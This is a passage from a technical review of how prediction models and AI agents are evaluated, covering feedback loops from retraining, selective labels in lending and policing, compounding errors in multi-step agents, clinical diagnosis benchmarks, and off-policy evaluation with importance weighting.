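$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

Here $\varepsilon$ measures how much the population can change when the model's settings change by one unit. $\gamma$ measures how strongly the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and $\beta$ limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change as the data or the settings change. For squared error on a single published risk, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are both 2, so $\varepsilon$ has to be below 1. $\varepsilon$ is 0.5 for the ward and 1.2 in the version that never settles.

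A second theorem shows that if the loss function is curved strongly enough, every stable model lies within a fixed distance of every optimal one. This bound is reassuring only if the population reacts weakly. For the ward, it allows the two published risks to differ by up to 50 percentage points, while the actual difference is 11.

The theory assumes that using the same model twice always produces the same population. That assumption would fail if doctors grew tired of false alarms and stopped responding. The theory also requires a loss with a single lowest point, which neural networks generally don't have. A team that retrains a large network on its own results therefore has no general guarantee that the process will settle, or that the resulting model will be good if it does.

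### Simulated retraining in intensive care

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care*, used data from 130,000 critical care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate the effects of using prediction models. Their preprint, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools* (2022), gives the details. In the first scenario, a hospital uses a model that predicts death and repeatedly retrains it on data from patients whose care it influenced. In the second, the hospital uses a model for acute kidney injury and later builds a new one for death. Preventing kidney injury also prevents some deaths, so the new model learns from records in which patients with dangerous signs often survived. In the third, the hospital uses both models at once, and acting on one model's prediction changes the patient's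 condition enough to make the other model's prediction out of date.

The researchers did not know how often doctors would respond or how well treatment would work, so they tried rates from 5% to 75%. In the first two scenarios, the rate is the share of correct warnings that prevented the event. In the third, it is the share that changed the patient's care, whether or not the change helped.

| Scenario | Score | No response | Low response | High response |
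|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortality model retrained on its own results, average over all rounds | Specificity | 0.60 | 0.48 (at 5%) | 0.41 (at 50%) |
| New mortality model, built after use of the kidney model | Specificity | 0.63 | 0.58 (at 5%) | 0.54 (at 50%) |
| Kidney model used alongside the mortality model | Effective accuracy | 0.45 | 0.44 (at 10%) | 0.33 (at 75%) |
| Mortality model used alongside the kidney model | Effective accuracy | 0.49 | 0.49 (at 10%) | 0.35 (at 75%) |

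The losses in the published paper are relative. The mortality model lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. The 39% loss was a fall from 0.44 to 0.27, which occurred when only 5% of correct warnings saved a life. In the second scenario, the new mortality model's specificity was 8% to 15% lower than it would otherwise have been. In the third scenario, the models reduced each other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%.

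Treatment saves few lives at low response rates, so much of the loss there may come from another assumption. In the first scenario, Vaid and colleagues also supposed that doctors would neglect 1% of the patients whom the model correctly labelled low risk, and that these patients would die. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die without the model. With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 44%, the model correctly flags 90 of them and correctly labels 396 of the 900 survivors low risk. Saving 5% of the 90 removes four or five deaths from the records, while neglecting 1% of the 396 adds about four, all among patients with low scores. The simulated hospital always set its cut-off to find 90% of deaths, so it would have to lower the cut-off to catch these patients, which would cause many more false alarms.

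The third scenario's result also depends heavily on the assumption that any change in care makes the other model's prediction wrong. The simulation treats the prediction as outdated after any such change, and effective accuracy counts every outdated prediction as wrong. In a real hospital, some of those predictions would still be right. The simulation is better evidence that these effects can occur than of how large they are.

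### Outcomes that nobody sees

Some decisions prevent anyone from seeing an outcome. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named this problem in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). If a judge jails a defendant, the court never learns whether he would have missed a hearing, and if a bank refuses a loan, it never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) points out that a test on a bank's records therefore measures a model's error only on people the bank accepted.

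D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes how this affected his work for a company that made small loans. When the AI rejected an applicant whom a loan officer had accepted, he could check whether that person had repaid. But when the AI accepted an applicant whom the officer had rejected, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. He could therefore test whether the AI would make lending safer, but not whether it would let the company safely lend to more people.

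Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution, called contraction, relies on differences between judges. Suppose a court assigns cases to judges at random. A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and a strict one releases 70, 10 of whom miss their hearing. The analyst takes the 90 people the lenient judge released, removes the 20 the algorithm rates riskiest, and counts how many of the other 70 missed their hearing. If 7 did, the algorithm would have done better than the strict judge while releasing as many people. The method can't evaluate an algorithm that would release more people than the most lenient judge does.

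It also provides no information about people whom every judge would detain. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) proposes treating the experts' agreement in such cases as a sign that they are right, and adding those cases to the training data. This fills the gap, but it also means that any mistake the experts share is treated as correct. For example, if every loan officer refuses applicants from one neighbourhood, the model will learn that those applicants don't repay.

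A randomised trial can remove part of the uncertainty. D'Amour explains a method by Ben-Michael and colleagues that compares decisions people make with and without an AI's advice. Suppose 1,000 loan applicants are randomly assigned to each group. Without advice, officers accept 700, of whom 630 repay and 70 default. With advice, they accept 750, of whom 678 repay and 72 default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid. But random assignment makes the total number of applicants who would repay about the same in both groups, so the advised officers must have refused about 48 fewer of them, while accepting 2 more who defaulted. This holds as long as the advice affects repayment only by changing who gets a loan.

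The trial gives a less precise answer about an AI that decides alone. Suppose the AI would accept 100 applicants whom the officers refused. If they would all repay, the AI makes 100 fewer errors on them than the officers did, and if they would all default, it makes 100 more. Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to narrow this range by combining data from both groups, but the data can't reduce it to a single number without further assumptions.

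*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) proves with a simple example that retraining on accepted cases can add to the problem. Every applicant would repay a loan, but 90% belong to one group and 10% to another. The model has a single setting, and raising it increases the small group's score and lowers the large group's. With complete data, the best setting is zero, which treats everyone alike. If the setting starts even slightly above zero, the lender accepts only the small group and sees that they all repay. Retraining then raises the setting to its maximum, although nobody's behaviour has changed and the large group was just as likely to repay.

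Valdrighi and colleagues suggest assigning the applicants whom the lender refused a range of plausible repayment rates, and training the model against roughly the worst case within it. They prove a limit on how far the resulting model can be from one trained with full information. The limit depends on how many people the lender refuses and how wide the ranges are. In a simulated lending market, the method did almost as well as retraining with everyone's outcomes. But a lender needs to know something about the people it refuses to narrow the ranges. If it knows nothing, it has to allow for any repayment rate from 0 to 100%.

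### Police patrols and recorded crime

Predictive policing combines selective labels with retraining. A program predicts where crime will occur, the police patrol there, and the crimes they discover become data for the next prediction. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with an urn that contains one ball for each recorded crime in two districts, with a different colour for each district. Each day an officer draws a ball, patrols the district of that colour and puts the ball back. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour.

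If both districts have the same crime rate, the program never learns this. The long-run share of patrols depends on the starting records and early luck. With one ball of each colour at the start, every split is equally likely. If an officer has a 10% chance of discovering a crime in one district and 11% in the other, the second district eventually gets all the patrols. The program's accuracy would then look excellent, because it would predict crime in the district the police patrol, and they would find crime only there.

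Ensign and colleagues simulated the process for two districts of Oakland, California, using estimates of drug use. The first district should have received 57% of the patrols based on those estimates, but it ended up with all of them when the data included only crimes that police discovered. Residents' reports help because they don't depend on where the police are. If reports and discoveries count equally, the researchers' formula gives the first district about 60%, only slightly too high. That figure assumes that residents of both districts are equally likely to report a crime, which is doubtful for drug use.

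The proposed correction is to discard discovered crimes in proportion to how often the police visit. If they go to one district 90% of the time, the program ignores 90% of the crimes they discover there and 10% of those they discover in the other. With equal crime rates, both districts then contribute equally to the data, but the program discards 82% of all discoveries. In simulations with PredPol, a commercial program, predictions moved close to the correct shares but remained noisy, which is unsurprising when so much data is discarded. The correction fails if the police never visit a district, because it can only reweight crimes that someone discovered.

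### The price of better data

The surest way to learn about neglected cases is to act on some of them deliberately, which computer scientists call *exploration*. A lender that refuses 300 of 1,000 applicants could accept 30 of the 300 at random. If 15 default, the lender loses money on 15 loans and learns only that the default rate among refused applicants is probably between 32% and 68%. Defaulting can also damage the borrowers' credit for years. A police force could send some patrols to random districts and train the program only on what those patrols discover. That would break the feedback loop, but distinguishing a 10% chance of discovering a crime from an 11% chance would take about 15,000 random visits to each district. Exploration is hardest to defend in bail decisions, where a court would have to release people whom a judge considers dangerous, so it is more realistic to use existing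 differences between judges.

Keeping records of a model's influence is less risky. Vaid and colleagues want hospitals to log when a doctor acts on a prediction, and they tested two ways of using such a log. One adds an input marking patients whose care an earlier prediction influenced, but the model tended to rely too heavily on it, and its accuracy on later patients fell. The other removes the influenced cases from the training data, which leaves fewer examples of the sickest people. In the first scenario neither method fully restored specificity, and in the second neither helped noticeably at high response rates. Without a log, the hospital may have to discard the data on every patient the model flagged, because it can't tell which warnings doctors followed.

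For hospitals that use several models, Vaid and colleagues also recommend repeating all predictions after every change in a patient's treatment. This requires new measurements each time, which is expensive, and for outpatients may have to wait until the next visit.

Jenkins and colleagues would go further and let models update themselves with every new patient. They propose constant monitoring and acknowledge that a model can affect its own data. But a system that updates itself without a log would go through the same cycle as the ward's model faster. For Utah's chatbot, a useful log would record what it recommended for each request, whether a doctor saw the recommendation before deciding, and what the patient received. If the state also sent some patients to a doctor at random, the log would need to include each patient's chance of being chosen, so that analysts could later weight each case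 correctly.

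## How do small errors add up over a sequence of decisions?

The ward model in the last section changed its patients' outcomes from one round of retraining to the next. An agent changes its own situation within a single task, because each action affects what it faces next. If evaluators score each step separately, an agent can get excellent scores even when it fails most of its tasks.

### Multiplying probabilities

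The simplest calculation assumes that every step has the same chance of success $p$, that the steps are independent, and that a single error ruins the task. The chance of completing $T$ steps is then $p^T$. An agent that gets 99% of steps right completes 37% of 100-step tasks, while one that gets 99.9% right completes 90%. Their per-step scores differ by less than one percentage point, but the more accurate agent completes more than twice as many tasks.

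Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, rearrange the formula to find the number of steps an agent can complete with probability $s$:

$$H_s \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

An agent that is 99% accurate at each step has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693. "The Illusion of Diminishing Returns" argues that tests of short tasks can therefore make progress seem to be slowing while the length of task that models can complete is still growing quickly.

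False alarms add up in the same way. Suppose a hospital checks its patients for sepsis once a day, using a test with a specificity of 95%. On any one day, 5% of patients without sepsis get a false alarm, but over 20 days 64% of them get at least one. To keep that figure at 5%, the test would need a specificity of 99.7%. If a nurse checks the patient after each alarm, a false alarm wastes a few minutes. A system that started antibiotics after every alarm would give them needlessly to nearly two-thirds of the patients without sepsis.

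The Utah patient who takes four drugs for five years would have 20 renewals if each drug were renewed once a year. If about 3% of those renewals were inappropriate, as in the pilot's first months, and no doctor caught the errors, she would have a 46% chance of at least one inappropriate renewal.

These calculations assume that errors are independent, which is rarely realistic. The chatbot might make the same mistake about the same patient every year, for instance because it never asks about a particular symptom. In the extreme case, 3% of patients would get 20 inappropriate renewals each and everyone else would get none. The total would still be 60 per 100 patients, but 3 patients would receive them instead of 46. When errors cluster, an agent can also complete more tasks than the formula predicts. If an agent gets 99.9% of steps right on half of its 100-step tasks and 98.1% on the other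 half, its average is still 99%, but it completes 53% of the tasks instead of 37%.

Per-step accuracy doesn't distinguish errors an agent can undo from those it can't. If an agent with 99% accuracy runs tests after each edit and repairs nine out of ten errors, only 0.1% of its steps do lasting damage, and it completes about 90% of its 100-step tasks. But testing afterwards doesn't help if the agent has deleted the only copy of a database, or if a patient has already taken the wrong drug.

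### Imitating an expert

Many agents learn by imitation. Developers record an expert at work and train the agent to choose the same action in each recorded situation. They can then test the agent on further recordings and report how often it agrees with the expert, which is a per-case accuracy metric. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the agent's own actions determine the situations it will meet, an important problem that this test leaves out.

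Suppose a learner trains on recordings of a good driver who always stays in the middle of the road. The recordings don't show how to steer back from the edge, because the driver never went there. If the learner drifts to the edge, it faces a situation it has never seen and may keep making errors for the rest of the journey.

Ross and Bagnell's result limits how much this can cost. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected total cost of following policy $\pi$ for $T$ steps, where no step costs more than 1. If the learner $\pi$ disagrees with the expert $\pi^*$ at a rate $e$ in the situations that the expert meets, then

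$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2 e$$

The limit on the learner's loss grows with the square of $T$ because the learner has $T$ chances to make its first error, and that error can spoil up to $T$ steps. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems do produce losses that grow this fast, so nobody can prove a much better limit without further assumptions.

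The table gives the average number of steps lost by a learner that agrees with the expert 99.9% of the time.

| Steps in the task | If an error spoils one step | If it spoils five steps | If it spoils all the remaining steps | Ross and Bagnell's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.05 | 0.2 | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 4.9 | 10 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 18.8 | 40 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 70.5 | 160 |

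When an error spoils everything that follows, doubling the length of the task almost quadruples the loss. The learner scores 99.9% on the expert's recordings throughout the table, so that score doesn't show which column applies.

Ross and colleagues proposed a training method called DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. The expert drives first, and the learner trains on the recording. Then the learner drives, and the expert says what she would have done in each situation. The developers add her answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat the process. If the learner tends to drift to the edge of the road, the training data will then include what the expert would do there.

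For a learner whose error rate is $e$ in its own situations, the limit becomes

$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uTe$$

where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If she can always get the car back to the middle of the road within five steps, $u$ is about 5, and the loss grows in proportion to $T$. If the car has gone over a cliff, she can't recover it either. In that case $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the new limit is no better than the old one. The error rate may also be higher than before, because the learner has more kinds of situation to master.

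The first phase of the Utah pilot produces some data of this kind, since doctors review cases in which the chatbot has chosen the questions. But the doctors also correct each wrong renewal before it takes effect, so the records contain no patients affected by an earlier wrong renewal. The chatbot will have to handle such patients if it later works alone.

Newer theoretical results are more favourable to plain imitation. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, studied learners trained with log loss, which penalises confident errors heavily. They analysed the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a run, instead of its error rate per step. A run with no departure adds no loss, and a run with one adds at most $T$. They proved that, for a given number of recorded runs, this chance need not rise with $T$, so the extra loss grows only in proportion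 to $T$.

The proof requires an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, and a learner that can represent the expert's policy and uses one rule at every step. When the expert's choices vary, growth with the square of $T$ can be unavoidable. Foster and colleagues also accept that imitation is probably unstable in practice for reasons the theory doesn't yet capture. Still, their result suggests that evaluators could make better use of the expert's recordings by reporting the share of whole runs in which the learner would have departed from the expert at least once. Multiplying that share by $T$ gives a limit on the loss.

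Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, tried the method on two small language models that repair software. At each turn, either the small model or a larger teacher model was picked at random to act, and the teacher was picked less often as training went on. Whichever model acted, the small model learned from the action the teacher would have chosen. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the two small models solved 27.3% and 29.8%, which was 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the best alternative training method. That alternative also trained on the small model's own runs, so training on those runs can't explain the gain by itself. Part of the gain probably came from the teacher's turns, which kept early runs from failing before they reached anything useful.

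*Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025) describes a simpler variant of DAgger in which the expert takes over at a random point and finishes the task. Developers can then test the finished repair and discard bad examples. The variant loses DAgger's guarantee because the expert's actions again determine which situations arise after the handover.

### Language models and their own errors

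Sinha and colleagues tested whether a language model's accuracy per step stays constant, using a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model receives a list of five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. At every turn it gets one of the words, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet by turn 15, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had stayed at 99% per turn, it would not have reached that error rate until turn 69.

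Accuracy fell as the runs went on, which could have been because the conversation was getting longer or because it contained the model's own mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the earlier answers so that a chosen share of them were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were nearly perfect when all the earlier answers were right, but became less accurate as the share of wrong ones rose. The researchers suggest that a model trained to continue text in the most likely way will tend to follow a series of errors with another error. This mechanism differs from the driver's, since the model isn't short of examples, but it still makes errors less independent.

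Models that reason in writing before they answer did not have this problem. At turn 100, the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were equally accurate whether the earlier answers were all right or all wrong. A separate test measured the longest list of words that models could add up correctly in one turn at least 80% of the time. GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, its result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps, a rate too low for any ordinary test of single steps to distinguish from zero.

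All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the task is artificial. Each step has one right action, and models get no credit for noticing and correcting a mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that earlier errors had the same effect in three more realistic tests of agents, including one on online shopping. The effect therefore isn't limited to adding numbers, but the experiments don't measure how large it is for an agent that repairs software or manages a patient.

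### Does an agent become less likely to fail as a task goes on?

Real tasks don't divide neatly into steps, so researchers often measure their length by how long a person takes. METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, has collected results on tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and related fields that take people anything from seconds to hours. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, found that a very simple rule fitted the results fairly well. For each minute that a person would need, an agent has the same chance of failing, so its chance of completing a task of length $t$ is

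$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

where $h$ is the agent's half-life, the length of task it completes half the time. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of doing Monday's work has only a 25% chance of doing both Monday's and Tuesday's. METR estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet could complete 59-minute tasks half the time and 15-minute tasks 80% of the time. The rule predicts 19 minutes for the latter, which is close given how noisy the data are.

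Hamilton (2026) refitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in which the failure rate can rise or fall over time. A shape parameter of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower value means a falling rate. The estimate was below 1 for every AI model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and 0.37 for people. In February 2026, Ord accepted this finding in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* and dropped the assumption of a constant rate.

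The choice of curve matters most for anyone who needs high reliability. If an agent has a half-life of one hour, a constant failure rate implies it can complete 52-second tasks 99% of the time. A Weibull curve with a shape of 0.6 reduces that to about 3 seconds. Ord notes that METR's own curve fits the data slightly better than the Weibull and gives a 99% figure 20 times as long as the Weibull's. We can't tell from METR's data which curve is right, so a company that needs 99% reliability has to test the agent on many short tasks instead of extrapolating from the 50% figure.

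These curves can also make an agent's failure rate seem to fall during a task when it doesn't, a problem Ord mentioned in a footnote in 2025. Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. The agent completes 55% of one-hour tasks. A single constant rate would predict 30% for two-hour tasks. The true figure is 38%, which looks like the result of a falling failure rate, but it is higher because most of the successes at either length are on easy tasks.

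Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a curve of success against task length like the ones Ord and Hamilton relied on can't rule out a failure rate that stays constant or even rises during a task. Repeated runs of the same task provide the missing information. In the example, the agent succeeds twice in a row on 38% of one-hour tasks, the same as its success rate in single attempts at two-hour tasks. A constant failure rate produces this match. If the rate fell during a task, two successes would be as likely as one success on a task more than twice as long, and if it rose, as likely as one success on a task less than twice as long.

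When Zhao applied this test to METR's two public data sets, no model showed clear evidence of a falling rate. In the older set, the rate seemed to rise for each of the five most capable models. In the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human times, and the rise was no longer clear for any leading model when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on.

The test assumes that a long task is like a short one continued, and no harder per minute. Nobody can check this with METR's data, because each task has only one length. An apparent rise in the failure rate could just mean that difficulty grows faster than the time a human needs. For now, there is no good reason to expect an agent that has completed the first hour of a task without failing to be less likely to fail in the second.

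### Finding out what is wrong

In Sinha and colleagues' task, the model always had the information it needed. A doctor usually has to gather it, and each question or test affects what seems worth asking or testing next. If a diagnosis depends on three findings and an agent has an independent 80% chance of asking about each, it will have all three only 51% of the time, however well it reasons about them. Medical exam questions don't measure this because they include the findings.

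*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) turned questions from medical licensing exams into simulated consultations. One language model plays the doctor, another plays the patient, a third provides test results, and a fourth decides whether the final diagnosis is right. *Benchmarking large language model-based agent systems for clinical decision tasks* (2026) reports that the version based on exam questions has 214 cases and gives the doctor up to 20 turns. All 11 models that Schmidgall and colleagues compared did much worse in consultations than on the original questions, and some fell to less than a tenth of their original accuracy.

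Failing to ask the right questions explains only part of this drop. The simulated doctor also has to name the disease without the answer choices the exam provides. Accuracy depended considerably on which model played the patient, which is partly a fault of the simulation. Human physicians did about as well as the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the consultations were hard for people too.

The models are also old. Schmidgall and colleagues released the first version of the study in May 2024, and *npj Digital Medicine* published it in April 2026 with results for models such as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.5. The figures are good evidence that an exam score can greatly overstate how well a model will do in a consultation, but they don't describe current models.

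When Llama 3 could keep a notebook from one patient to the next, its accuracy rose by up to 92% in relative terms. Its work with one patient then affected how it treated the next, so the order of the cases could change its average score.

Ashraf, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *MedCTA*, tested 18 models on clinical tasks that required software tools. Most failures came from calling tools incorrectly, choosing the wrong ones or stopping too soon. Giving the models the correct sequence of tools helped a great deal but didn't remove all the errors. So the models failed both at gathering evidence and at interpreting it, and a test that supplies the evidence measures only the interpretation.

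### MAI-DxO and MIRA

Newer systems do far better in simulated consultations. Microsoft's MAI-DxO uses a language model to play a panel of doctors who propose diagnoses and choose the next question or test. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the benchmark Microsoft built for it from 304 difficult cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system starts with a short summary, and another model, the gatekeeper, reveals a finding only when the system asks for it. The benchmark scores both accuracy and the estimated cost of visits and tests.

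The journal *Science* published the results in October 2026. MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 83% of cases, according to 박 (2026) in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, an article for the Korean news site iNews24. Doctors got 22% right without reference material and 36% with textbooks and internet searches. On a separate set of emergency cases, the system scored 80% and doctors 47%. Its estimated testing costs were a third to a half of what existing systems cost.

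The comparison somewhat favors the system because the doctors were generalists, and a hospital would normally refer cases this difficult to specialists. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) adds that the results depended heavily on the underlying language model and that the gains from Microsoft's design were limited in emergencies.

Counting the cost of tests improves on measuring accuracy alone, but someone still has to decide how much a correct diagnosis is worth. Suppose one agent is right 80% of the time and spends $2,000 per patient, and another is right 85% of the time and spends $4,000. The more accurate agent is the better choice only if an extra correct diagnosis is worth more than $40,000. That depends on whether the diagnosis would change the treatment, which varies from disease to disease.

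The simulation also leaves out much of the harm of testing. Every published case involves a disease that doctors eventually identified, so the simulation can't measure how often the system would pursue an illness in a healthy person. When the system orders a test that the original doctors did not, the gatekeeper generates a plausible result. These results may be less misleading than real ones, which include false alarms. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish any effect on patients. Microsoft has begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

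*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in June 2026, describes MIRA, an AI agent that researchers in Dresden and Heidelberg helped to develop. Working inside a simulated hospital record, MIRA questions a patient played by another AI, orders tests, prescribes drugs, schedules procedures and arranges admissions, choosing from more than 85,000 options. It gave the right diagnosis in 88.9% of more than 500 real emergency cases, according to The Decoder's *AI systems rival doctors in new Nature studies*. It did at least as well as two groups of physicians, but the groups had only four and six members.

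MIRA's high score shows that it can carry out a long series of actions without losing track of the diagnosis, which many models in AgentClinic could not do. But the right answer in each case was the diagnosis in the hospital's records, and the simulated patient could tell MIRA only what a doctor had written down. Real patients forget things and may mention something nobody recorded.

The evidence is weakest for the treatments MIRA prescribes. Its simulated patients don't get better or worse because of a drug, so an early mistake doesn't make later decisions harder the way it would in a real hospital. Evaluators can compare MIRA's prescriptions with those of the doctors who treated the patients, but when the two differ, the records can't show which treatment was better.

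## How can old records estimate the value of a new policy?

Any new policy raises the same problem as MIRA's prescriptions. An evaluator can score a classifier on held-out records because each one contains the right answer, whatever the classifier outputs, but a treatment record contains the outcome of only the action taken. *Off-policy evaluation* tries to estimate the value of a new policy (the target policy) from data collected under a different one (the historical policy).

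### Agreement with past doctors

The easiest score to compute is how often the new policy picks the same action as the doctor did. This measures how closely the policy imitates doctors, but a policy can get better results than they do only by sometimes choosing a different action.

The invented clinic shows how misleading agreement can be. It sent 180 of its 200 frail patients and 80 of its 800 robust patients to a doctor.

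| Policy | Agreement with the clinic's choices | Hospital admissions per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Send only the frail | 90% | 80 |
| Send no one | 74% | 100 |
| Send everyone | 26% | 60 |

Sending no one agrees with the clinic almost three times as often as sending everyone, but it leads to 40 more admissions.

Some researchers instead check whether patients did better when their treatment happened to match the new policy. In the clinic, a policy of sending no one would look excellent by this test, because the patients who skipped the visit were mostly robust and rarely ended up in hospital.

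Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, found the same fault in research on sepsis. They plotted patients' death rate against the difference between the dose each patient received and the dose a learned policy recommended. Deaths were lowest where the difference was zero, but this didn't show that the policy worked, because the graph had the same U shape for a policy that chose doses at random and one that never treated anyone. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so any policy that mostly recommends small doses will appear to match what survivors received.

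### Weighting the records

Old records are simplest to use when a lottery decided who received treatment. For example, a hospital gives each of 100 patients a 20% chance of receiving a new drug. Twenty patients receive it, and 12 of them recover. To estimate how many would recover if everyone received the drug, the analyst counts each treated patient five times, once for herself and four times for untreated patients. The 12 recoveries then count as 60, so the estimated recovery rate is 60%. The untreated patients get a weight of zero because the new policy would treat everyone.

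In general, let $b(a\mid s)$ be the probability that the historical policy takes action $a$ in situation $s$, and $\pi(a\mid s)$ the probability that the target policy does. Each case gets the weight $\pi(a\mid s)/b(a\mid s)$, which in the lottery is 1/0.2 = 5. If $r(s,a)$ is the average outcome of action $a$ in situation $s$, the weighted outcomes have the average

$$\sum_a b(a\mid s)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{b(a\mid s)}\,r(s,a)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,r(s,a)$$

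The historical probabilities cancel, leaving the average outcome under the target policy. This method is called importance weighting, or importance sampling.

Weighting also works when the chance of treatment differs between patients, as long as the analyst knows each patient's chance. The clinic sent 90% of frail patients and 10% of robust ones to a doctor. To estimate what would happen if it sent everyone, the analyst gives each frail patient who saw a doctor a weight of about 1.1 and each robust one a weight of 10. Among those who saw a doctor, 36 frail patients and 2 robust ones went to hospital. After weighting, these count as 40 and 20, which gives the correct total of 60 admissions.

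Weighted data carry less information than their number suggests. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted cases that would be as informative:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the lottery, the effective sample size is 100²/500 = 20. The estimate describes 100 patients but is only as precise as one from a study of 20, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 39% to 81%. In the clinic, 260 people saw a doctor, but the effective sample size is about 122 because most of the weight falls on 80 robust patients.

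### Why long sequences are difficult

Over a whole trajectory, the weights for the separate steps multiply:

$$w_{1:T}=\prod_{t=1}^{T}\frac{\pi(a_t\mid s_t)}{b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

The probability of a trajectory also depends on how the patient responds to each action. But her responses to the same actions have the same probabilities under both policies, so those probabilities cancel, and the analyst doesn't need to know how the treatment works.

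Multiplying the weights makes the method very inefficient for long sequences. If the target policy always picks one action and doctors picked it half the time, each matching step has a weight of 2 and each mismatch a weight of 0. After ten steps, about one trajectory in 1,024 still matches, and its weight is 1,024. A hospital with 10,000 records would rely on about ten patients. For a 20-step treatment, it would need more than ten million records to have ten matches. In Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis data, only 25 of 3,855 test patients had a nonzero weight, and most of them had unusually short stays.

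*Per-decision importance sampling* reduces the waste. An action on day five can't affect an outcome on day two, so the day-two outcome needs only the weights for the first two days. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, write the ordinary and per-decision estimates for one trajectory in a form equivalent to

$$V_{\text{ordinary}}=w_{1:T}\,(r_1+\dots+r_T),\qquad V_{\text{per-decision}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T} w_{1:t}\,r_t$$

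and average them over all the trajectories. (Researchers often discount later outcomes, which the formulas here leave out.) Both estimates are unbiased, meaning that they would be right on average over many data sets. The per-decision version usually varies less from one data set to the next. It has no advantage when the only outcome comes at the end, as with survival.

*Weighted importance sampling* deals with a different problem. If the lottery had happened to treat 28 patients and 21 had recovered, the ordinary estimate of the recovery rate would be 28 × 5 × 0.75/100, or 105%. Dividing by the sum of the weights (140) instead of the number of patients (100) gives 75%:

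$$V_{\text{weighted}}=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,G_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

where $G_i$ is the total outcome of trajectory $i$. The result can never fall outside the range of the observed outcomes. In exchange, the analyst accepts some bias. With a single trajectory the weight cancels, and the estimate is simply that trajectory's outcome. On average, that is the value of the historical policy, as Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out. With more data, the estimate moves toward the value of the target policy. An analyst can also combine the two methods by dividing by the sum of the weights at each step.

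Another solution is to choose a target policy that is easier to evaluate. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* (Matsson, Litman and Johansson, 2025) builds policies from the treatments doctors choose most often for similar patients. If doctors already pick the target action 90% of the time, 35% of ten-step trajectories match, and each matching trajectory has a weight of less than 3. But a policy so close to current practice has less room to improve on it.

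### A learned model of long-run value

An analyst can learn the effect of each treatment step and combine these effects, without looking for patients who received the whole plan. *Fitted Q evaluation*, which Le, Voloshin and Yue (2019) introduced in *Batch Policy Learning under Constraints*, does this by learning a function $Q(s,a)$. $Q(s,a)$ is the expected total outcome if a patient in situation $s$ receives action $a$ now and every later decision follows the target policy.

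The algorithm starts with an arbitrary guess, $Q_0$. The records supply many single steps, each with a situation $s$, an action $a$, an outcome $r$ and the next situation $s'$. For each step, the algorithm calculates

$$y=r+Q_{k-1}\big(s',\pi(s')\big)$$

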